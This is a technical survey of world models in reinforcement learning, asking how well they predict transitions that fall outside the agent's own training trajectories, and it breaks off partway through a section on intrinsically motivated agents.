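# Do the world models of reinforcement-learning agents predict experiences the agent has not had?

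## World models in reinforcement learning, and what counts as a new experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. At each time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment, which is everything that responds to the action, then returns a numerical reward and the next observation. Some agents also learn a world model, a function (usually a neural network) that predicts the next observation or state, and often the reward, from an action and what has happened so far. A robot with an accurate world model can predict the result of a move before making it. But the model learns from trajectories, which are recorded sequences of the agent's own observations and actions, and these cover a small part of what could happen.

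A toy kitchen illustrates the terms. Its floor is a grid of tiles, with a sink, a fridge, a shelf and a table along the walls. A robot can step in four directions, pick up a mug, put it down and turn the tap. A human cook also walks around the room.

### The agent, the environment and what the model has to learn

The state s fully describes the kitchen at one moment: the robot's tile, the cook's tile, where the mug is, whether it holds water, and whether the tap is running. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ comes next when the agent takes action a in state s. If the robot steps towards an empty tile, T puts nearly all the probability on the state with the robot on that tile. If it tries to step into the fridge, it stays on the same tile in the next state. T also includes the cook's habits, since the robot does not control them.

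A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions. The agent looks for a policy with a high expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight.

The robot rarely has access to the full state s. Its camera, for example, does not show the inside of a closed fridge. The usual formalism for this is the partially observable Markov decision process. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) gives its standard form: states, actions, T and a reward function, plus a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent has to work from its history h, the observations and actions so far. If the cook put milk in the fridge ten steps ago, that fact is in h but not in the current image. A world model then estimates p(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | hₜ,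 aₜ), the probability of the next observation and reward given the history and the action.

Some networks predict the next video frame without taking an action as input. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that such a network averages over whatever behaviour its data contain, so a planner cannot use it directly to compare one action with another.

### How agents train and use a world model

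The agent stores its trajectories in a replay buffer. During training, the network predicts each next step in short segments drawn from the buffer, and its weights are adjusted to reduce the error. The policy that produced the stored data is called the behaviour policy. While an agent is still learning, its behaviour policy changes, so the buffer holds a mixture of trajectories from less skilled early policies and more skilled later ones.

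An agent can use the trained model to plan as it acts. In model-predictive control, the agent searches for a sequence of actions that does well in the model's rollouts, which are chains of predictions where each output becomes the model's next input. A common search procedure is the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences at random, keeps the best, samples again near those, and repeats. The agent takes the first action or first few, observes the result, and plans again, which limits how far prediction errors can accumulate.

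The other main use is to train the policy inside the model, "in imagination". Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1991 set this pattern. In its present form, as Alonso and colleagues describe it, the agent collects data in the real environment, the world model trains on all the data so far, the policy trains on rollouts of the updated model, and the steps repeat. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this background planning. Variants differ in how far they rely on predicted data. Dyna treats predicted transitions as real and feeds them to an ordinary learning algorithm, whereas the Dreamer family of agents computes its policy from predicted data alone (He, Moerland and colleagues, *What model does MuZero learn?*, 2023).

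The cycle corrects some of the model's errors. Suppose the kitchen model wrongly predicts that the robot can walk through the table. The policy, trained in imagination, will learn to take that shortcut, the real robot will bump into the table, and the next round of training will include the bump. The agent can therefore do well with a model that is accurate only in the situations its current policy leads to, or ones close to them. The correction stops when data collection stops, and it never covers the parts of the kitchen that the policy has no reason to visit.

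### Four types of model, and what each lets a researcher score

Some world models reconstruct observations. One is DreamerV3, presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023). It compresses each image into a code. A recurrent network carries a memory forward from the previous code and action, and a predictor uses only that memory to predict the next code before the image arrives. A decoder turns the memory and code back into an image, and other outputs predict the reward and whether the episode continues. Training penalises errors in all of these, as well as the gap between the predicted code and the one the encoder then computes. To imagine, the model runs on predicted codes in rollouts of 16 steps. Researchers can score the decoded images, rewards and predicted endings, and can also inspect the images themselves. Hafner and colleagues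 gave the model five frames of a maze and a full list of actions, and had it predict the next 45 frames without seeing any more images. Pixel error is a crude score, though, because a slightly wrong shade on the kitchen wall can add more error than a missing mug.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts only in a learned latent space, so it needs an encoder and a predictor but no decoder. In *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), the encoder maps an image to a vector z of 192 numbers, and training minimises the squared distance ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² between the predicted and actual next vectors. With this loss alone, an encoder could make prediction perfect by giving every image the same vector, which would retain nothing about what the images show. LeWorldModel prevents this collapse with a second loss term that pushes the vectors towards a bell-shaped spread in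 all directions. Because each model's encoder defines the space in which researchers measure its error, an error of 0.1 in one model can't be compared directly with an error of 0.1 in another.

Researchers therefore add indirect tests, such as training a small probe to read physical quantities off the vector. On Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a block to a target position, a linear probe's estimates correlated at 0.99 with the block's true location and 0.90 with its angle. A probe on an encoded image shows what the encoder kept, not whether the predictor moves the block correctly. Researchers also train a decoder afterwards to turn the vectors into images, or measure surprise, the gap between prediction and outcome, at impossible events. LeWorldModel's surprise rose significantly when objects teleported, but not when they changed colour.

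Some world models generate video frames. DIAMOND, the agent of Alonso and colleagues, does this with diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. Its network learns to remove noise from a corrupted next frame, given the previous frames and actions. To predict, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in several passes. The finished frame then becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so errors in one frame can carry over into later ones. A separate network predicts reward and the end of the episode. Alonso and colleagues chose this design because compressing frames into discrete codes can lose small details that matter, such as a distant traffic light. Trained entirely inside its world model, with 100,000 real actions per game, the agent reached a mean score of 1.46 over 26 Atari games, on a scale where 1 is human level. Researchers can check the model by comparing its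 frames with the true ones or by playing it like a game. Sharp frames can still be wrong, and a prediction that looks plausible but departs from the environment's true dynamics counts as a hallucination.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which turns the observation into a hidden state and updates that state once for each hypothetical action. From each hidden state it predicts only the immediate reward, the value (the expected return from there on) and the policy (the move that a tree search would favour). Training unrolls the model for five steps and compares these three quantities with recorded ones. The hidden state does not have to resemble the environment's real state, and a MuZero-type model trained to fetch mugs has no output for where the cook will stand. Researchers can score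 the model's value prediction error, which He and colleagues define as the absolute difference between the discounted reward that a sequence of actions actually earns and the sum that the model predicts for it.

### Three measures

One-step error is the average distance between prediction and outcome when the model starts each prediction from the true history. Rollout error at horizon k is the same distance after the model has run k steps on its own outputs, given the recorded actions. The two can differ greatly. If the kitchen model misplaces the robot by one tile, it may later predict a collision with a table that the real robot has already passed. He and colleagues found that MuZero's value errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily over longer ones, even for the policy that had gathered the data.

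How the distance is measured depends on the type of model. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers several types, measures error at 5 and 25 environment steps in each model's own prediction space, and how much that error changes between the training task and a new one. Randomness also limits how low the error can go. When the cook turns left or right at random, even the true T gives only the probability of each next state, so a fair score has to compare probabilities.

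Task return, or the share of attempts that succeed, measures what the agent achieves in the real environment. For a working robot, it is the measure that matters most, but it is the least direct evidence about the model. DreamerV3's policy takes as input the memory and code that the world model computes, but it picks each action without running the model forward to compare outcomes. MuZero still played Atari well when Schrittwieser and colleagues cut its search to a single simulation, which leaves the choice of move to the policy network.

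Low prediction error also does not guarantee success. In *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform for such tests, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) recorded the prediction errors of successful and failed plans on Push-T, and the two sets of errors largely overlapped. One reason, according to Zhu, is that a small error in states the policy visits can do more harm than a large error in states it never visits.

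### Five grades of new experience

Suppose that under its training policy, the robot always takes a mug from the shelf, fills it at the sink and carries it along the north wall to the table. The model trains on a thousand of these trips. What would count as an experience the robot has not had?

**Grade 1** is new trajectories from the same policy. The robot makes another hundred trips. The mug starts at a different place on the shelf and the cook is elsewhere, so the sequences are new, but most single steps closely resemble recorded ones. This is the ordinary held-out test in machine learning, and in a kitchen this small, a lookup table of past transitions would pass it.

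**Grade 2, trajectories from another policy in the same environment.** A different program drives the same robot, to sweep the floor or to wander at random. T is unchanged, but the mix of states and actions is different. How much is new depends on how far the two policies differ. A second mug-fetching policy may add almost nothing, while the random one may take the robot into corners that no training trajectory reaches. The cook's behaviour can also look new, because a cook who steps aside for a passing robot may react differently to one that blocks the sink, and the training data contain no example of that reaction.

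**Grade 3, familiar states and actions in new combinations.** The robot has stood by the fridge, held a full mug and put mugs down, but it has never put a full mug down by the fridge. Nam and colleagues define this grade formally by breaking the state into factors, such as the robot's tile and the mug's contents, and listing the values each factor takes in training. They do the same for the actions. All possible combinations of those values form one set, and the combinations that occurred in training form a smaller set inside it, called the joint support. A test belongs to this grade if it stays within the larger set and much of it consists of combinations that were rare or absent in training. Since T is the same, a model that had learned T would pass. Training data alone cannot guarantee that a model will pass, because models that make the same predictions for every recorded transition can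 make different predictions for unrecorded ones.

**Grade 4** covers new object properties, layouts or physics. For example, the mug is heavier, the sink has moved to the opposite wall, or the floor is wet and the robot slides. Zhu writes the transition function as p(s′ | s, a, e), where e indexes the environment, and e first changes at this grade. Unlike the recombined kitchen, these changes may test a model unfairly. If the wet floor looks dry, no model could foresee the first slide, although after two or three slides the history would contain enough information to predict the next. A failure may therefore come from missing information or from poor learning. Nam and colleagues leave such tests out of their benchmark because the tests may require more than a reusable model of the dynamics should provide. A new cook with different habits also belongs in this grade, even if the room looks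 the same.

**Grade 5** is a wholly new environment, such as a workshop with a vice and a drill. Solid objects may still block the robot's way, but little else is certain to carry over. The difference from a heavily altered kitchen is one of degree, but the evidence is now counted in environments instead of transitions. A million transitions from one kitchen are still a sample of one environment, so anything the model has learned about rooms in general has to come from training in many of them.

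Other researchers categorise new experiences differently. The stable-worldmodel tests on Push-T start with the expert trajectories used in training, then move to held-out expert trajectories, then to a random policy, and finally to a random policy with altered colours, shapes and sizes. They have no separate level for recombination. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) describes games in which known entities appear together for the first time, and others in which an entity takes on a role it never had in training.

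### Why a score at one grade does not carry over to the next

A world model's error rate is an average over the test data, so it depends on how often each kind of transition appears there. Suppose a robot puts a mug down by the fridge in one of every thousand transitions in the training policy's data, and the model gets all of these transitions wrong and all others right. Its error rate on new trajectories from the same policy is 0.1%, which is accurate but low only because the policy rarely does this. If the robot switches to a tidying policy that puts a mug there at every fifth step, the same model in the same kitchen is wrong 20% of the time.

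A puzzle experiment shows that results can change abruptly between grades. In *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) trained a small network to complete 6 × 6 number grids that obey a fixed base rule and two to four extra rules from a pool of 49. The puzzles involve no actions, so they are a parallel to world models and not a direct test of them, but the authors controlled exactly what was new. The network received the extra rules as a symbolic description, as two solved examples, or not at all. The design and training recipe stayed the same, while the set of training puzzles varied with the kind of gap under test.

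| What is new in the test puzzle | Symbolic description | Two solved examples | No rule information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 99.2% | 95.2% | 60.5% |
| The combination of familiar rules | 98.5% | 95.4% | 65.4% |
| A pair of rules never active together in training | 67.6% | 82.3% | 63.1% |
| A rule with parts never seen together in training | 34.6% | 65.0% | 52.1% |

The figures are the share of grids that the network completed without a mistake. The symbolic description looks like the best choice in the top two rows, but in the bottom row it does worse than giving the network no information. The easier tests had not revealed this weakness. Adding training puzzles in which the relevant parts occurred together largely repaired the loss, so the format can still be useful.

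Results can differ even within one grade. In the stable-worldmodel tests, changing the background colour on Push-T cut LeWorldModel's planning success from 50.8% to 6%. PLDM, another latent-space model, had the same drop, but its performance did not fall when Maes and colleagues changed the agent's shape. The grades sort tests by what is new in them, and a higher-numbered grade is not always harder. For example, an encoder that copes with an unfamiliar policy may fail in a repainted kitchen, even though repainting does not change T.

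The claim that a world model generalises is therefore too vague on its own. It could mean that the model predicts another hundred trips to the sink, or what happens in a workshop the agent has never entered, and experiments can confirm the first and refute the second. Researchers can test the claim once it is clear which behaviour policy produced the training data and what differs in the test.

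## Theory: what an agent's own data can and cannot tell its model

Each transition in a replay buffer records one action in one situation and what came next, but not what the other available actions would have done. An agent that plans has to compare actions, and its model can only infer the unrecorded outcomes from similar situations elsewhere in the data. Several mathematical results concern when that inference can work and how much its errors can harm the agent's performance.

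### How a predictor can learn to ignore actions

Imagine a long corridor where the action "right" moves the agent one cell forward (+1) and "left" moves it one cell back (−1). In the training data, 95% of the actions are "right". Nam and colleagues give a general formula for the next states that appear in such data:

T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the behaviour policy chooses action a in state s. The integral averages over actions, so T^π gives the distribution of next states under this policy and no longer depends on the action. In the corridor, T^π gives a 95% chance of moving +1 and a 5% chance of moving −1, an average move of +0.9.

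A predictor can therefore ignore the action, always add 0.9, and do fairly well. It misses by 0.1 after "right" and by 1.9 after "left", so its mean squared error on the policy's data is 0.95 × 0.1² + 0.05 × 1.9² = 0.19. If a test makes both actions equally likely, the large misses make up half the data instead of a twentieth, and the error rises to 1.81. The true model scores 0 on both. A more consistent policy widens the gap:

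| Share of "right" in the training data | Constant prediction | Error on the policy's own data | Error when both actions are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +0.9 | 0.19 | 1.81 |
| 99% | +0.98 | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| 100% | +1 | 0 | 2 |

A predictor that expects no movement has an error of 1 in every case. At 95%, learning the policy's habit removes 81% of that error, and learning what the actions do removes the remaining 19%. The second part falls to about 4% at 99% and to zero at 100%. In a model trained on images, it is an even smaller share of the total error, which also includes errors in the lighting, the textures and everything else in the picture.

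A collapsed model is no better for planning than a video-prediction network that takes no actions as input, because it predicts the same outcome for "left" and "right" wherever the goal is.

Expert demonstrations make the problem worse. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) points out that the more a task's success depends on precise actions, the less the expert's actions can vary. A model can fit such data well while ignoring the commanded action and predicting an expert-like outcome whatever the robot does. Nam and colleagues found signs of this in trained models, whose predictions changed less with the action in regions where the expert nearly always did the same thing.

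One remedy is to reweight the training examples. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) describes a method called ADIGen, which multiplies each example's loss by the action's estimated probability under a uniform choice divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. In the 95% corridor, each "left" gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10 and each "right" a weight of about 0.53. The constant predictor's training error then becomes 1.81, so ignoring the action no longer gives a low error. At 99%, each "left" has a weight of 50 and what the model learns about "left" depends on a few heavily weighted examples, while at 100% the data contain no "left" examples to reweight.

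### Joint support, marginal support and the gap between them

The data from the 95% corridor contain the answer, because both actions occur and a model that fitted every transition perfectly would have to learn what each does. Some other policies produce data that don't contain it, even though the agent has visited every place and tried every action.

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of ten cells with a wall at each end. It can start in any cell and always heads for the middle, so it goes right in cells 1 to 5 and left in cells 6 to 10. The marginal support of a variable is the set of values it takes anywhere in the training data. Here, the position takes all ten values and the action takes both. Combining them freely gives 20 pairs, but only ten occur in the data. Those ten are the joint support. The missing ten are "left" in cells 1 to 5 and "right" in cells 6 to 10. Nam and colleagues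 call this difference the combinatorial gap.

Very different models can fit these data without error. In the true model, the agent moves as commanded unless a wall stops it. In another, the agent drifts one cell towards the middle whatever the command. These two models disagree on all ten missing pairs. Each missing pair could lead to any of the ten cells, so 10¹⁰ deterministic models have zero training error. More trips by the same policy, however many, would not eliminate any of them. Which one a network learns depends on its architecture and training. A preference for simple rules may not help much, because "drift to the middle" is about as simple as "move as commanded".

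The same construction works for any deterministic behaviour policy π in a deterministic environment. Nam and colleagues define a model T̂(z, a) = T(z, π(z)), where z is the true physical state. For any action a, this model predicts the result of the action the policy would have taken, so its error on the policy's data is zero. Its errors show up when it is tested on the state-action combinations missing from that data. If two actions lead from the same z to different next states, the model must be wrong about at least one of them, because it predicts the same next state for both.

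### When each variable depends on only a few inputs

A model can sometimes predict what happens in a new situation if its data covers the situation's parts. For example, ten switches that are each on or off have 1,024 possible configurations. If the next position of each switch depends on only two of the ten, there are four input combinations to learn per switch, or 40 in total. Data that includes all 40 can determine what happens in configurations that never occurred.

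Nam and colleagues state a sufficient condition based on this idea. They write the next value of each state factor k as T_{k,r}(u_k), where u_k contains only the few state and action variables that affect factor k, and r is the current regime, such as free motion, contact or grasping. A new situation requires no extrapolation if, for every factor, the values in u_k occurred together in training under the same regime.

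The kitchen robot has never put a full mug down by the fridge. Where the mug ends up depends on the robot's tile and action, not on what is in the mug. If the robot has put an empty mug down by the fridge, its data contain everything needed to predict where a full one would end up. If it has never put any mug down there, the condition fails for the mug's position, even though the data include that tile and that action separately.

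When the condition holds, the error of the whole prediction is at most √(Σₖ εₖ²), where εₖ is the largest error in the learned rule for factor k on the inputs seen in training. The proof also assumes that the true state contains all the information needed to predict the next one, that the environment's rules stay the same, and that the trained model has learned the separate rules and can identify which regime applies. The last assumption is strong. Data on the ten switches determine the right answers only for a learner that is already restricted to two inputs per switch and can find out which two. The bound also depends on each rule's largest error, but training reduces the average error, which can be low even when a rule is badly wrong on a rare input.

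The ten-cell corridor fails the condition, since the next cell depends on both the position and the action, and half of those pairs are missing. A stronger assumption can still help fill most of the gap. Nam and colleagues describe the additive form f(cell) + g(action) as a favourable case for motion without interactions. Even if the model is assumed to have this form, the original data are not enough, because f alone could account for the drift to the middle. But if the agent goes left from cell 3 once and arrives at cell 2, g("right") must exceed g("left") by 2, because the data already include a move right from cell 3 to cell 4. This difference fixes the prediction for every pair. The model now gets seven of the nine pairs still missing right. For the other two, "left" from cell 1 and "right" from cell 10, it wrongly predicts that the agent passes through the wall, because motion follows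 a different rule there and the data include no contact with the wall.

### From one-step error to value error

How accurate does a model have to be? Kearns and Singh introduced a standard answer, the simulation lemma, in 2002. It compares the expected return V of a policy in the real environment with the return V̂ that the model predicts for the same policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. The model may misjudge the expected reward by at most ε_R. For every state and every policy, its next-state probabilities may differ from the true ones by at most ε_T in L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences. Then

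|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

Let the discount factor γ be 0.99, the one-step error ε_T be 0.01, and the rewards be exact. The largest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the bound is 0.99 × 0.01/(2 × 0.0001) = 49.5. If a model puts half a percent of its probability on the wrong next states, its estimate of a policy's value could be off by about half the largest possible return.

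Lobel and Parr show that this is too pessimistic. The usual proof allows the model to misplace another 0.5% of the probability at every step for ever, which eventually adds up to more than 100%. They instead track how much of the predicted distribution still overlaps with the true one. After t steps that share is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t, which leads to

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

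With the same numbers, the bound falls to about 33.1. No tighter bound is possible under these assumptions, because a simple case reaches it. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model predicts a 0.5% chance per step that it breaks down for good. The true return is 100, but the model predicts about 66.9.

A bound of 33 out of 100 rules out the worst errors but is too loose for most decisions. An agent that picks the policy that looks best in the model can lose up to twice the value error, or about 66, compared with the truly best policy. To guarantee a value error of at most 1, ε_T would have to be about 0.0002, some fifty times smaller. Some papers measure one-step error as total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance. If the 0.01 is in those units, the original bound is 99 and the tighter one about 49.7. Shorter horizons give much smaller bounds.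 With γ = 0.9 and an L1 error of 0.01, the tight bound is 0.43 out of a possible 10. Real models often have smaller value errors than these bounds allow, since one-step errors can cancel or lead to states of equal value.

The bound mainly requires the model's error to be small at every state and for every policy. A held-out test on the agent's own data measures only the average error over the states and actions that the behaviour policy produces. Suppose a model of a corridor predicts T^π for every action, giving a 95% chance of +1 (one cell right) and a 5% chance of −1 (one cell left). It reproduces the distribution of the behaviour policy's movements exactly, and if the reward depends only on position, it also predicts that policy's expected return exactly. For a policy that always goes left, its L1 error is 1.9 out of a maximum of 2. After ten steps of that policy, the real agent is ten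 cells to the left of its starting point, while the model's mean prediction is nine cells to the right.

To evaluate a policy, a model must therefore be accurate in the states and actions that the policy brings about. For a planner, this includes every plan it seriously considers. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* describes a second stage of ADIGen training, called retargeting, which replaces the uniform action weights with the planner's distribution over actions. But that distribution changes whenever the model does. And if the training data lack the planner's preferred action, retargeting, like reweighting, cannot make up for the missing data. Sampling more rollouts for each plan averages out random variation in the predictions but leaves any systematic error in place.

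### What a learned model adds to stored experience

An agent can also learn without a world model, by training a value function on the transitions stored in its replay buffer. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that the buffer is already a perfect model of everything the agent has seen. A learned model can improve on it only by generalising to transitions that the buffer lacks. But value functions generalise too, so this does not explain why a model would generalise better.

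Their theorem gives part of the answer. Suppose the agent knows that its environment belongs to some class of deterministic environments with a fixed reward function. Each environment in the class has an optimal action-value function Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The agent can use a dataset to narrow down the candidate Qs in two ways. The model-free way keeps every Q that satisfies the Bellman optimality equation on the recorded transitions, which means that Q(s, a) equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The model-based way discards every environment that contradicts the recorded transitions and keeps the Qs of the rest. Young and colleagues prove that the model-based way never leaves more candidates than the model-free way and sometimes leaves fewer. If the class is tabular, meaning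 that it includes every possible mapping from states and actions to next states, both ways leave the same set.

A kitchen with two taps shows where the difference comes from. The robot knows that both taps open in the same direction, but not whether that is clockwise. One tap empties into a floor drain and has no effect on reward, and the other fills mugs. The robot turns the drain tap clockwise and water flows. The value is the same whether the drain tap is open or closed, so this transition fits the value functions of both possible kitchens, and the model-free way learns nothing from it. The model-based way rules out the kitchen where taps open anticlockwise, so the robot now knows how to fill a mug. If the two taps were unrelated, as the tabular class allows, turning the drain tap would provide no information about the mug tap.

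For this reason, Young and colleagues doubt that MuZero-type models, which train only on rewards, values and policies, get the full benefit of learning a model. The theorem assumes that the true environment is in the known class and that both methods start with the same knowledge, but neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for neural networks.

To test whether networks show the effect in practice, Young and colleagues built a 3 × 3 grid world with a goal in one corner and walls in some cells. The agent's observation included the walls' positions. Every training set contained all transitions from the one-wall layouts, plus a varying amount of data from a few two-wall test layouts. The test layouts combined walls that the agent had seen one at a time. All three agents learned values with a deep Q-network. One trained on the stored transitions, one on a world model's one-step rollouts, and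 one on ten-step rollouts. An agent failed if, in any cell of a test layout, most of its 30 training runs chose the wrong action.

| Two-wall transitions in the training data | Stored transitions only | Model, 1-step rollouts | Model, 10-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Only those on the path to the goal | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Only those from the cell farthest from the goal | fails | fails | succeeds |
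| None | fails | fails | fails |

The second row shows the benefit of generalising. In one of the test layouts, the correct move from the bottom middle cell is "right", and the data contain no other action there. In every one-wall layout, "up" is better than "right" from that cell, so Young and colleagues expected the model-free agent to wrongly prefer "up" in the test layout too, and it failed as they predicted. The model could predict the outcomes of moves missing from the data because each outcome depends only on the agent's cell and whether the cell it tries to enter contains a wall. This is the sparse dependence of the earlier argument, and a plain feedforward network learned it without any built-in knowledge of walls. The network predicted the agent's next position almost perfectly for all transitions in the test layouts.

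Every rollout started from a stored state, so without two-wall data the agents never practised in a two-wall layout, even in imagination. The failures in the bottom row therefore do not show that the model predicted badly. Young and colleagues suggest that planning at decision time would have helped.

In larger experiments, where agents collected their own data, the benefit of a learned model depended on whether the environment had reusable structure. The simple learned model beat replay in two environments when they were complex enough, one with randomly generated mazes and one with buttons that the agent had to switch on. In an open grid where the inputs for different locations were unrelated, the model could not apply what it learned at one location to another, and it fell further behind replay as the grid grew.

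An agent can earn a high return with an inaccurate model, as a third environment, PanFlute, shows. The agent sends signals up several pipes and earns a reward only if all the signals reach the end at the same moment. With nine pipes, random behaviour achieves this about once in 387 million attempts. Some agents with learned models did better than one with the exact rules. The learned models wrongly predicted partial rewards when only some signals arrived together, and these mistakes apparently guided the agent towards the real reward. When Young and colleagues froze the model at different stages of training, agents learned fastest with a model from an intermediate stage and more slowly with the more accurate models from later stages.

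### What competence at many goals implies about a model

The arguments so far start from an agent's data and reach conclusions about its model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead start from what an agent can do and infer what it must have learned. Their result applies to any agent that takes a goal as input, even one without a separate world model.

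A goal in their setting is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the sink, then turn the tap", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. The environment has finitely many states, the agent observes them fully, every state is reachable from every other, and the rules do not change. The agent's policy is deterministic. Under these assumptions, an observer can work out an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P from the agent's choices alone, with

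|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to offer the agent two bets. Suppose the kitchen robot's gripper picks up a mug with an unknown probability p. The observer tells the robot to either step left and then succeed in at most k of the next 100 attempts, or step right and then succeed in more than k. A competent agent chooses the likelier outcome, so it steps right when k is small and left when k is large. If p is 0.7, it switches near k = 70, and dividing that k by 100 gives the estimate of p. The observer needs to see only the first step for each k, and can repeat the procedure for any other transition.

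The guarantee still allows substantial errors. For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent that never falls short of the optimum, a depth of 51 limits the error to 0.1, and limiting it to 0.01 takes a depth of 5,001. If an action has two possible outcomes and the model is off by 0.01 on each, its L1 error is 0.02, and the simulation lemma then allows a value error of 49.7 out of 100 at a discount of 0.99. For rare events, the bound is weaker relative to the event's probability. For P = 0.01 and a depth of 51, it is about 0.02, twice the probability, so even an optimal agent of that depth might have a model in which the event is impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent need not learn low-probability transitions. They also prove that an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes need not encode any transition probabilities.

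The theorem's main limitation on the question of new experience is that it assumes an agent that succeeds at every goal up to some depth, from every starting state. Such an agent can already cope with situations that its training policy never reached. The theorem shows that this agent must have learned the transitions, but not that training on a narrow set of trajectories will produce such an agent. It also does not establish whether the agent uses the encoded model to plan.

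Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The result still holds for agents that choose at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin between the two bets and reveal nothing. The result also holds when the agent cannot see the full state, but Cifuentes gives two reasons why this is less impressive than it looks. First, the goals in the proof have no time limit, so after the first step the agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts, and it only has to reason about which bet is more likely. Second, the goals refer to the true state, which the agent might never observe. If they referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

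### How well the assumptions fit trained agents

The theorem does not directly apply to an agent such as DIAMOND, which trains on the score of one game and does not accept goals of this kind. It is difficult to apply to agents that do accept such goals because the same failure rate has to hold for every goal.

Small shortfalls compound with depth. If an agent does 95% as well as the optimum at each sub-goal, independently of the others, its success relative to the optimum at depth n is 0.95ⁿ, or about 7% at depth 51. The theorem's bound for P = 0.5 is then 0.37. Greater depth tightens the bound through one part of the formula but loosens it through the other. The bound never gets below about 0.27, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for an agent that most people would call competent.

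In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a general version of this problem affects every suboptimal deterministic agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal. For any failure rate below 1, such an agent exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal, so it cannot be uniformly competent at goals of unlimited depth.

The extraction method may still work where the guarantee does not hold. Richens and colleagues tested it in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound useless. Yet the models they recovered had a low average error that shrank with depth at about the predicted rate, which shows that the method can work with imperfect agents. But the agents had learned from the trajectories of a random policy, which tries every action wherever it goes, so the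 experiment does not test what happens when the training policy avoids part of the environment.

Lu and colleagues replace the global guarantee with one for each transition. They use goals whose best achievable success depends on the probability P of a single transition and on nothing else in the environment. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most δ, with δ below one half, the error for that transition is at most

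1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, this bound is 0.037, compared with 0.075 for the earlier one. Its second term does not shrink with depth, so for the same P and δ the earlier bound is tighter above a depth of about 530. The larger gain is that incompetence in one part of the environment no longer weakens the guarantee for another. For example, an agent may have an accurate model of the route to the sink and a useless one of the area behind the fridge, and the test treats the two separately.

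Lu and colleagues gave agents two tasks in a maze with 625 cells. The agents planned with models built from the transition counts of random walks. For any transition missing from those walks, the models gave all outcomes equal probability. The agents found near-optimal routes to a key and a door placed at transitions that had passed the test. But when a pen and paper lay at transitions that had failed it, the agents behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The result shows that one agent's model can be reliable in some parts of an environment and useless in others. It doesn't show how a neural network would have done in the same places, because these models could not generalise.

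An agent's behaviour alone does not reveal which parts of its model are accurate. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, an observer can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour counts as competent. Their test therefore compares the agent's choices with the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, which has to come from a simulator or recorded data. If the agent's own policy never produces a transition, recorded data on that transition have to be collected with a different policy.

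## Prediction tests on other agents' experience, with moving objects and a social partner

A second agent in the same environment can supply test data that the first agent's policy never produces. Scoring the first agent's model on those data is a grade 2 test. Researchers at Stanford developed tests of this kind between 2018 and 2023. Their agents had no task, and each received an intrinsic reward that it computed for itself, for example from its model's errors.

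### Learning about objects by seeking them out

*Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) places a simulated agent in a room ten metres square with one or two objects of various shapes. The agent receives camera images. It can move, turn, and push or twist any visible object within two metres. While its main model trains, a second network learns to predict how large the main model's error will be after each possible action, and the agent favours actions with a high predicted error. At first, its own movements produce large errors. Once it has learned to predict those movements, only objects still produce large errors, so it starts to seek them out. In the one-object room, this agent had the object within reach in 61% of frames, compared with 0.4% for an agent that acted at random.

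For the test, Haber and colleagues ran a random policy in 16 copies of the room, one for each shape. They collected 4,800 examples with no object within reach and 4,800 with one. Each model then predicted which action the agent had taken from the images before and after it and the neighbouring actions. This is inverse dynamics, the reverse of a world model's usual task. The model classified each part of the action, such as the sideways push, as negative, near zero or positive.

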